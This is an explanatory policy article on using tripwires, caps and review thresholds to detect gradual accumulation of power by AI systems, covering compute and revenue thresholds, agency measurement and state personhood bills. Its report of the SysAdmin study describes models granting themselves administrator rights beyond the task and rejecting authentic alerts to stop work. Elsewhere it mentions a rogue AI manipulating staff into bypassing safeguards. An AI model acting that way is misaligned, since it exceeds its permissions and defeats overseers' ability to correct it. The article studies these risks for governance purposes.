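# Tripwires and thresholds against the gradual accumulation of power by AI systems

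## Why slow accumulation of power by AI sets off no alarm, and what a drawn line adds

Tripwires and thresholds are limits that people set in advance on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may own, decide or influence. A tripwire is a measurable condition that starts a planned response when it is met. Some limits are caps, which forbid anything beyond a maximum. Others are review triggers, which require people to examine the situation but forbid nothing by themselves. Disclosure duties require someone to reveal that an AI system wrote a message, took a decision or used a resource. Governments have long set comparable thresholds for bank capital, public debt, the ownership of broadcasters and pollution.

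The case for setting thresholds for AI rests on a worry that AI systems could gain power slowly. If control over money, decisions and public opinion passed to them gradually, there might never be a moment when anyone felt obliged to object. Many accounts of AI danger instead describe a sudden event, such as a system breaking out of its operators' control, which people would at least notice.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

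*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this worry the name later writers use. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work and thought to function. That need protects people even where nobody is steering, but AI could remove it.

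Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn by working, and their spending directs what firms produce. If AI systems do most of the work, wages stop reaching most households, and firms hand AI systems their decisions on hiring, investment and suppliers. The change could be hard to see. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative" disempowerment, people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the "absolute" form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable.

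Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs and practices that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. Once AI systems can write, spread and select content among themselves, a harmful idea no longer needs healthy human communities to survive. States also depend on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police who can refuse an order, and for officials who apply the law with some discretion. The nearest precedent for a state without that dependence is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or other rents and can ignore its taxpayers.

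Problems in one system also spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state redistributes AI profits to people without work, for example, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

This argument rests on reasoning about mechanisms, because nobody has observed an economy that runs without human labour, and rentier states are only a partial analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual-risk scenarios from August 2026, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled well short of replacing most workers, much of the dependence on human workers would survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the outcome as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every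 realistic means of restoring it. By that test, people could lose much of their influence and still be able to regain it, and a drawn line could do some good during that period.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence as a start, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the share of widely consumed content created by people. They also suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that refuse the limits may outgrow those that accept them. They leave the location of the critical thresholds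 as a research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends the question to military systems and warns that people might detect small losses of control only after they had ceded authority.

### Where the accumulation comes from

Power could reach AI systems by persuasion, by profit or by drift, and a defender faces a different problem in each case.

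A misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those of the people it works for, could persuade them to give it more access, money or freedom to act. One of the more speculative risks in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) is a "rogue" AI that manipulates a developer's employees into bypassing safeguards, or manipulates large numbers of users. Such an AI can choose the size and order of its requests.

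People who profit from handing control to an AI system have their own reasons to do it, whether or not the system encourages them. A vendor wants a larger contract, and a manager wants lower costs. Each delegation benefits a few people who know about it, while many others each lose a little control without knowing.

Power can shift gradually to AI systems without anyone intending the overall result. Each firm delegates because its competitors do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the result at the scale of humanity as an "accumulation of local (and often rational) delegations", and observes that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority. Nobody is therefore responsible for objecting. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, expects competition from teams of people and AI before competition from AI systems working alone. If people with assistants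 outperform people without them, and the assistants pull the work away from what unaided people would have valued, influence shifts to the assistants even though people are still formally responsible for the work.

At any single step, an observer often cannot tell which of these processes is at work. If a line is drawn on a quantity, people can act when it is crossed without first determining the motive.

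### Why every step passes

Scholars of international conflict call this pattern salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) models a state's choice to expand by repeated small seizures and finds the method more attractive when, among other conditions, retaliation would be costly and reversal unlikely. The phrase goes back at least to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who in the late 1940s claimed to have got his rivals to cut away their own parties slice by slice. Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of bargaining and deterrence, stated the principle in a line quoted in *Salami Tactics*: "One can begin his intrusion on a scale too small to provoke a reaction".

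A small calculation shows why the defender gives way. Suppose that control over a set of decisions is worth 1,000 units to the people who hold it, and that it passes to AI systems in 100 equal steps. The loss from each step is small at first, because people still have enough control to correct mistakes, and grows with later steps. If the total loss after *k* steps is *k*²/10, step *k* alone adds (2*k* − 1)/10. Blocking any one step means giving up 20 units in forgone savings, political effort and ground lost to competitors. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

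| Step | Loss from this step | Cost of blocking it | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 5.9 | 20 | 90 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 20 | 250 |
| 80 | 15.9 | 20 | 640 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 20 | 1,000 |

Even the last and worst step does less damage than blocking it would. A defender who weighs each step by itself therefore allows all 100 and loses everything, despite having seen every step and judged its damage correctly. Blocking them all would be no better, since the defender would lose 2,000 units by refusing 100 times. A single refusal achieves little. Step 31 looks like steps 30 and 32, so refusing it gives nobody a reason to expect another refusal, and the request is made again.

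Now suppose the defender announces at the outset that AI systems may hold at most 30% of these decisions, and uses 50 units to write the rule and arrange the measurement. The first 30 steps pass, and the defender loses 90 units. Step 31 alone would take only another 6.1, but letting it pass would show everyone that the limit does not hold, and the remaining 910 units could be lost the same way. The defender therefore refuses, because refusing takes only 20 units. If the other side tests the limit again, each refusal takes another 20 units, and the defender still loses less than the total through 42 such tests.

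The calculation assumes that the defender will refuse. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds "when the chips were down". If everyone expects the defender to abandon the limit, step 31 has no greater consequences than it did without one. The calculation also favours the defender by keeping the loss from refusing constant at 20, because companies that gain wealth from each transfer can spend it on making the next refusal harder. This is a reason to draw the line early. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI usage by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes), similarly argues that legislators should pass the tax before governments living on AI revenue lose their incentive to look after citizens.

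The quantity that the line measures also matters. *Credible Commitments*, a text on deterrence, describes the Cold War tripwire as a passive threat, which the United States set up and had to act on only if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. It notes that an opponent can erode such a threat with steps too small to activate it. A rule that called for review of any single transfer above five percentage points would fail in this way in the example above, where every transfer is one point. A line on the running total counts steps of every size.

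Regular measurement also changes what officials look at. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative scenario set around 2049, describes governments that keep rushing to sectors in visible collapse while human participation erodes elsewhere. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but governments do often neglect slow problems for urgent ones. Reporting a figure every quarter puts the slow change on the agenda before there is a crisis.

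### The parts of a tripwire

A working tripwire has six parts, which can be illustrated with a city that lets AI agents place purchase orders. The quantity is the share of purchasing, by value, that AI systems commit without human approval. The level is the share that triggers a response, say 20% in any quarter. The measurer is the city auditor, who computes the share from payment records. The consequence is that the city grants AI systems no new purchasing authority until the council has voted on the matter in public. The custodian is the body that declares when the level has been crossed and is accountable for the tripwire, perhaps a committee that relies on the auditor's figure. The revision rule sets who may change any of these parts and how, for instance by a two-thirds vote that takes effect after six months and never while a crossing is unresolved.

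Leaving out one part can make the others ineffective. Without an independent measurer, the city will probably take its figure from the vendor. If no consequence is attached, crossing the line leads only to a report. The rule for revision is easy to neglect because it seems to concern the distant future. But if a simple majority can raise the level from 20% to 21% on the day of the crossing, the council is back in the position of the defender in the table, facing one more step that is easier to allow than to resist.

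### From what a model can do to what it holds

The word "tripwire" became common in AI governance through if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published in September 2024. A developer that makes such a commitment promises to apply a set of safeguards, Y, to any of its models that has a dangerous capability, X, and to delay release or further development until those safeguards are ready. In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The footnotes suggest a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. Y requires that users be reliably unable to extract the advice and that terrorists be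 highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system.

According to the primer, tests are usually easier than the real task, so a developer can leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the capability is near. Outside audits, and eventually regulation, would be needed to check that companies keep their commitments. The primer adds that early voluntary commitments might include an escape clause that releases a company if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published their own capability thresholds by the time the primer appeared.

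Three months later Karnofsky proposed criteria for choosing tripwires. The capability should be tied to a plausible threat, require mitigations that are hard to put in place, and threaten very high damage, with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. It should also be a capability that could emerge fairly soon, and its description should guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. He arrived at six candidates: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyber operations, one on persuasion, and one on automating AI research itself. He set aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, so he covered what to measure and where to set the limit in much more detail than who should be responsible for it.

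A tripwire on capability may miss an AI system's growing power. A developer can test a model's capability in a laboratory before release, but its power depends on what people have connected it to: the accounts it can draw on, the decisions they let stand, and the audience that reads its output. A mediocre model that screens every benefit claim in a country holds a good deal of power and might cross no capability threshold, while a brilliant model on an isolated computer holds almost none. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize this, since their scenario needs no sharp jump in what AI can do. Power also takes more work to measure, because the evidence is scattered among thousands of users and changes after release. However, people can take power back by cancelling a permission or a contract, which they cannot do with a capability once the model's weights are public.

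In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that risks that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that noticing and reacting to them may work better than precommitment. He is right about anticipation, since nobody can yet say what share of decisions a society can delegate before it gets into trouble. But reacting case by case fails for the cases in the table, because no single one justifies the effort of reacting. A review trigger partly addresses both points by committing people in advance to examine the total when it reaches a set level, while leaving them free to decide what to do about it.

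### Rules, standards and a persuasive opponent

Whoever draws a line also has to decide how precise to make it. Lawyers distinguish a rule, whose content is set before anyone acts, from a standard, whose content a judge or regulator decides afterwards. "AI systems may commit at most 20% of purchasing without human approval" is a rule, while "AI systems may not exercise undue influence over purchasing" is a standard.

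*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more afterwards, both for people working out what they may do and for the adjudicator who judges what they did. If a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard and saves *a* each time someone applies it, it is cheaper after more than *W*/*a* applications. For example, a rule that costs an extra $400,000 to draft and saves $20,000 per case breaks even after 20 cases. Gradual delegation consists of many similar cases, which favours a rule. Fast technical change favours a standard, because outdated rules must be redrafted at further cost.

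Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily work out in advance how it applies to them. A purchasing department that knows its share is 19% knows it should stop before reaching the 20% cap. But precise rules also prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. The 20% cap could block automatic reorders of printer paper but allow a single contract that lets an AI system choose all future suppliers.

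People get around the rule by splitting orders or by having a clerk approve hundreds of them unread, and an auditor can look for both in the records. Relabelling does little to get around a standard, because the regulator is allowed to look at the substance. People can instead argue persuasively that a particular influence is not undue, and a capable AI system, or a vendor using one, can produce such arguments with very little effort.

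Suppose a review board applying the standard wrongly approves a harmful request 10% of the time. If a petitioner can rephrase the request and try again, and each attempt is independent, the chance of approval passes 50% by the seventh try and reaches 88% by the twentieth. If better arguments raise the board's error rate to 30%, the chance passes 50% by the second try. A precise rule removes most of these opportunities for error, because the board only has to determine what the share is. Under such a rule, the board will refuse some transfers that would have done good. That loss may be worth accepting if the board cannot reliably tell a sound argument from one that is only persuasive.

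The two forms also combine well, since a number can start the review and a standard can govern the judgement inside it. People who want more delegation will then argue about the definitions, such as what counts as human approval, and about the rule for revision. These questions come up far less often than individual requests, so the custodian can take months over them and have people with no stake in the outcome check the case.

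## Choosing what to measure and where to put the line

The purchasing rule in the city example measures the share of spending that AI systems commit without human approval. The city could instead have measured the money in accounts that AI systems operate, the permissions that staff have granted them, the number of residents who read their messages, the computing power used to train the underlying model, or the revenue of the company that sells it. All of these tend to rise as AI systems gain power. Some are much easier to measure than others, but the easiest are mostly the least direct measures of power.

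*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the same trade-off for AI regulation in general. Regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor proxy for risk. Statistics on how people use a model after its release may track risk well but are difficult to collect. Researchers have no agreed principle for deciding how much accuracy to give up for an easier measurement.

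### Four tests for a quantity

A quantity suits a tripwire if it meets four conditions. Someone other than the vendor can observe it, ideally from existing records. A rise in it means that AI systems can change more outcomes. It is hard to keep under the threshold by dividing the same influence into smaller pieces. And a threshold set this year will still describe roughly the same situation in five years.

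| Quantity | Observable | Close to power | Hard to split | Stays meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets and accounts under AI control | Partly, from bank records | Yes | Only if linked accounts count as one | Yes, after adjusting for inflation |
| Share of decisions taken without a person | From the deployer's own logs | Yes, if weighted by the stakes | Partly | Until human approval becomes a formality |
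| Permissions granted | Yes, from access-control records | Yes, for what a system could do | Only if linked agents count as one | Partly, since better models do more with the same permission |
| Audience reached | Yes, by the platform | For opinion only | Only if linked accounts count as one | Partly |
| Training compute | Mostly, from developers and cloud providers | No | Partly | No |
| Developer revenue | Yes, from company accounts | No | Only if the law counts whole corporate groups | Partly |

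No quantity passes all four tests. Banks already keep records of assets, but they cannot always tell whether an account's owner or the owner's AI agent is sending the payment instructions. A threshold for AI-controlled money therefore requires someone to register which accounts agents operate.

The share of decisions made by AI systems is the measure closest to the worry about gradual disempowerment, but it depends heavily on how people count decisions. Suppose an AI agent places 1,000 orders for printer paper at $40 each and signs one office lease for $2 million. The lease is 0.1% of its decisions by number and 98% by value. Weighting by value works for purchasing, and a benefits office could weight by how many people a decision affects and how much they stand to lose. The records usually belong to the organisation that delegates the decisions, as with Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, so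 an outside auditor needs a legal right to see them.

Permissions describe what an AI system could do, so they can expand well before any harm occurs. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI* notes that the EU's AI Act already links systemic risk to a model's reach, autonomy and access to tools, as well as to its capabilities. But reach alone can be misleading. An AI system that writes a weather notice for a million readers probably has less influence than one that privately advises ten thousand people on how to vote.

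People can stay under a threshold by splitting money among accounts, permissions among agents or audiences among websites. The obvious remedy is to add linked pieces together and compare the total with the threshold. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary for businesses, the European Commission takes this approach in its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems. Regulators would classify AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as a single system, and would treat agents that coordinate their actions the same way. Adding human involvement would not take a system out of the high-risk category either.

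The best single measure of a slow transfer of power is probably the share of decisions that AI systems make, weighted by what is at stake. The permissions those systems hold give an earlier signal. Both measures depend on records that deployers mostly don't share, which helps explain why lawmakers have so far relied on compute and revenue.

### Measuring agency and power-seeking directly

Some researchers want to measure an AI system's independence or power-seeking directly instead of using a proxy. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose a scale for agency, which they treat as separate from intelligence. Its three dimensions are preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking a person), and goal persistence (how hard it keeps trying to reach a goal after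 its first attempts fail).

The method uses probes, which are simple statistical models that take a language model's internal activity as input. Researchers would first run the language model through scenarios that show more or less of each dimension of agency, and train a probe to score the difference. A second probe would find the direction in which the internal activity shifts as that dimension increases. While the language model runs, software would push its activity along that direction until the score reached a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". Earlier researchers used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

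With such a scale, regulators could require tests before deployment, set lower limits for sensitive uses and impose a ceiling on all systems. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores. But Boddy and Joseph say their proposal still needs empirical validation. Nobody yet knows what score is dangerous, or whether a score means the same thing in different models. The measurement also requires access to a model's internals and, like a capability test, doesn't account for what people have connected the model to.

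*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested behaviour instead, by putting seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in charge of a sandboxed Linux computer. It defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. Each task could be completed harmlessly, but also gave the model an opportunity to take more power than it needed. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor could also give itself permanent administrator rights.

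Each of the seven models completed a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The conditions varied whether the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether they included a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts. Another language model judged the logs and flagged 51 tasks (1.8%) as power-seeking. Human reviewers upheld 40 flags and overruled 11. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models below 1.6%. To check the method, the researchers also told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

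These low rates are mildly reassuring about models released up to early 2026, but they would be hard to turn into a tripwire. The rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Models that needed 16 to 20 turns to finish a task sought power in 8.7% of cases, against 1.0% when they needed five or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro got its high score partly by starting tasks it had not yet been assigned, which the researchers attribute to hallucination. The reviewers also read only a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge had cleared, and assumed from this that the judge had missed nothing.

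A more worrying result came from runs in which Azarm and colleagues interrupted the model with a security alert, carrying the correct code, that told it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 rejected them as unverified in about 40% of runs. The study counted these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, so a regulator watching only the power-seeking score would have missed them.

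Thresholds on dangerous capabilities are also hard to set. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) finds that researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need before people could lose control of it, and about the component skills, such as whether the system must be able to copy itself. Nobody yet knows at what level a given capability becomes dangerous, and a system might combine several capabilities that each fall short of their own threshold. Companies also set different thresholds. For AI research, Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates.

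Stix and colleagues therefore turn to conditions outside the model that people can control today. These are the deployment context (the task and its setting), affordances (the tools and resources a system can reach), and permissions (what it may do with them). A system that can open a social media site has an affordance, but it may lack permission to post there. Stix and colleagues advise granting only the affordances and permissions required for the task, and reassessing them at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

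They expect these restrictions to weaken over time. Wider permissions make AI systems more useful, and more advanced systems may persuade people to grant them. Judging each permission by whether its task needs it also brings back the problem of the 100 steps, because each grant may be necessary. A threshold for the total would help. For instance, the city could count how many of its agents may both choose a supplier and release the payment, and start a review when the number reaches a set level.

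### How training compute aged

Training compute is a proxy that can quickly go out of date. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, required developers to report safety-testing results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

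Regulators had good reasons to choose compute. Large-scale computation is an essential input to frontier models, and officials can express it as an objective number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that a compute threshold allows early intervention. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas capability tests require an existing model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains that the thresholds let governments single out the few potentially dangerous systems and leave the great majority alone.

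*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute at the frontier of the time and 10²⁶ above it. A threshold above the frontier applies only to future models, whose capabilities are hard to predict, though models at the frontier may already be dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁴ would be more cautious but could burden many harmless models. The paper recommends using compute mainly as an initial filter to select models for closer examination.

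More efficient training soon began to undermine these lines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations when legislators drew the line takes about 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. The decline is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

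Developers can also improve a model without adding much compute that counts towards the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list four ways: fine-tuning a model substantially, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more compute at run time. Reuse includes distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training run.

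Compute at run time causes the most trouble, because it improves results with no further training at all. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ord gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in run-time compute

If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute, the four extra orders of magnitude make it perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute is still below both legal thresholds, even though it performs like a model above them. Ord cautions that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, although OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

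Ord considers adding run-time compute to the threshold but sees a serious difficulty, because the present thresholds apply to a model, whereas the new one would depend on how each customer used it. He also suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover the example above but make the rule more complicated. As of September 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that run-time compute was not covered by the EU's threshold, the former US one or emerging British guidance.

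Developers kept spending more on training, so more models crossed the fixed thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ in early 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months. For 10²⁶, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026.

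The threshold has therefore become both too low and too high. It covers a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier, and misses small models as capable as the ones legislators had in mind. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to relieve local firms. Cheaper training, however, is a reason to lower it. Moving the threshold in either direction makes one of the two errors worse, so regulators need a second criterion. The EU has one, since the Commission may also designate individual models below the threshold, as its July 2025 guidelines explain (reproduced by PPC Land, 2025).

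The Commission can also change the number by a delegated act, which it adopts itself. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold as one of the Commission's priorities in February 2026, and includes work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks it postponed. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by more than half in the nine months from July to April.

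Critics think compute thresholds are a mistake. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari would keep them as a first screen. That seems right as long as officials don't assume that a model below the threshold is safe.

### What revenue adds

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, use both training compute and company revenue to decide which rules apply to a developer. Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026, after the other two. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier obligations on developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million.

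Revenue is easy to check, and a company with more than $500 million of it can afford to comply. It also gives some indication of how widely customers use the company's products. But revenue is only loosely related to power. A laboratory funded by investors may have a very capable model and almost no revenue. Another may give its model away, so that millions of people depend on it without adding to its sales. A large company may exceed $500 million because of a business that has little to do with AI.

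A revenue threshold also takes effect late. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written when SB 315 was still a bill, explains that the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer that first passed $500 million in February 2027 would therefore take on the heavier duties only in 2028. The law also phases in its requirements. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it was signed on 6 July 2026, most obligations start in January 2027, and annual independent audits start in January 2028, almost 18 months after the signature.

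### How far below the danger to put the line

Delays this long affect where to put the line as well as what to measure. If people need a year to notice that the line has been crossed and respond, AI systems may have gained much more control by the time the response takes effect. The line therefore has to be below the level people want to avoid.

Suppose the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Call the highest tolerable level the limit. The detection delay runs from the actual crossing to the moment when the custodian knows about it, and the response time runs from then until the response works. During these two periods the quantity doubles (detection delay + response time) / doubling time times. To stay within the limit, the line has to start that many halvings below it:

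line = tolerable limit × 2^(−(detection delay + response time) / doubling time)

In the city, the auditor might need six months to notice a crossing, because the figures cover a full quarter and take another quarter to prepare. The council might need six more months to vote and change the contracts. If the AI share of purchasing doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that year. A limit of 20% therefore requires a line at 20% × 2⁻³ = 2.5%, so that the share reaches 20% only as the response takes effect.

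Here are the lines for the same 20% limit with other delays and rates of growth.

| Doubling time | 6 months to detect and respond | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 6 months | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 12 months | 14.1% | 10% | 7.1% |

A faster response lets people use more AI safely. If the city halves its total delay to six months, it can raise the line from 2.5% to 7.1% with the same protection. It could halve the delay by having the payment system compute the share every day, or by writing the freeze on new purchasing authority into contracts in advance. With a delay as long as the one before the first Illinois audits, the line would have to be below 1%, so low that a single new contract might cross it.

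The formula is an approximation, because growth slows as the share approaches 100%. A common way to allow for this is to assume that the odds (the AI share divided by the human share) double instead. At 20% the odds are 0.25. Three halvings bring them to about 0.031, or a share of 3.0%, so the simple formula's 2.5% was slightly too strict. The difference grows with higher limits. For a limit of 60%, the simple formula gives 7.5% and the adjusted one about 16%.

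The adjusted version also shows the problem with waiting until 20% to respond. If the council's decision took a year to take effect, the odds would rise from 0.25 to 2 in that time, and AI systems would be committing two-thirds of the city's purchasing.

A wrong doubling time is more dangerous than ignoring the levelling off, because it can make the line too lenient. If the share doubles every three months, it will grow from a line at 2.5% to 40% within the year by the simple formula, or to 29% by the adjusted one. People often have to estimate growth from a few early figures, when the share is so small that one large contract can double it. It is safer to use the fastest growth that the evidence makes plausible, and to recalculate the line as more figures come in.

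The formula also requires a tolerable limit as an input. Kulveit and colleagues left the critical thresholds open, and no experiment has settled them since. One practical approach is to base the limit on how much work people could take back. If AI systems handle 20% of the orders and the city switches them off, the remaining staff must process 25% more. At 50% they must double their output, and at 80% they must do five times as much. If a city knows its staff could handle 25% more work for a few months, it has a reason to set the limit at 20%. The city should lower the limit if staff leave or lose their skills.

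### When a false alarm is worth the cost

A low line gives earlier warning but causes more false alarms. The AI share of purchasing may pass 2.5% and then stop growing, or the auditor may have misclassified a few large orders. People who use the line need to decide how sure they must be before they act.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If people respond, they waste the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*. If they do nothing, they suffer the cost of a miss with probability *p*, where that cost is the extra damage compared with responding in time. Responding is cheaper on average when *p* × cost of miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × cost of false alarm, which rearranges to:

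respond when *p* > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

Suppose that missing a real problem would cost the city $1 million. A needless review costs $5,000 in staff time, so a review is worthwhile once the probability of a real problem exceeds about 0.5%. A needless freeze on AI purchasing costs $250,000, so the council should wait until that probability exceeds 20%. The city can therefore start a review on weak evidence and freeze purchasing only if the review finds good reason to.

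This is why an alarm that is often wrong can still be useful. In the tests by Azarm and colleagues, people upheld 40 of the judge's 51 flags (78%). The other 11 were false alarms, raised on 0.4% of the 2,760 harmless tasks. If power-seeking were rarer, at one task in 1,000, only about one flag in five would be correct at the same error rate, even if the judge caught every case. At one task in 10,000, about one flag in 40 would be correct. In the city example, that would still be enough to justify a review, but not a freeze.

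Scher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a proposed treaty on AI development. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and recommend low thresholds because they think setting them too high would be much worse than setting them too low. The ban would cover new training runs at the scale of existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

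The rule is less helpful when the harm from a miss is enormous and uncertain. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, people should respond at a probability of 0.01%, but no current measurement can distinguish that from 0.001%. The threshold then depends almost entirely on how bad the person applying the rule believes the catastrophe would be, so people who doubt the danger can accept the rule and still reject a low threshold.

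False alarms can also make later alarms less effective. Stix and colleagues warn that "crying wolf" over minor incidents could make people sceptical about loss of control in general. If the council freezes purchasing three times for nothing, it may ignore the fourth crossing. Because of this loss of trust, the city should require a higher probability that a problem is real before it makes a public or disruptive response. A quiet check of the records does little harm to trust, so the city can make one at every crossing.

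## Capping what AI systems may own, spend or control

The simplest cap is zero. If AI systems may own nothing, nobody has to choose a tolerable level, estimate a doubling time or weigh the harm from false alarms. Several US states have passed or considered such laws, which deny AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. People have this capacity from birth, and companies acquire it when they register. An entity without it cannot buy land or be sued for damages.

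### The Ohio and Missouri bills

Representative Thad Claggett introduced Ohio's House Bill 469 in September 2025, and legislators in Missouri introduced a nearly identical bill that December. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* and the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1769* share a definition of "emergent properties", a term neither bill uses again. Strohacker (2025) pointed out the unused definition in Ohio's bill in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official summary for Ohio legislators.

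Both bills declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them any form of personhood. They define AI as any software that can simulate humanlike functions such as problem solving, even by following fixed rules, so an old chess program would probably count. They also bar AI systems from marrying, which matters in practice because spouses often manage each other's money and medical care.

Under the property clause, AI systems are not legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" anything, including land, patents, bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system produces or manages legally belongs to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. Those may be three different companies, and neither bill specifies which takes priority. A separate clause voids any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company.

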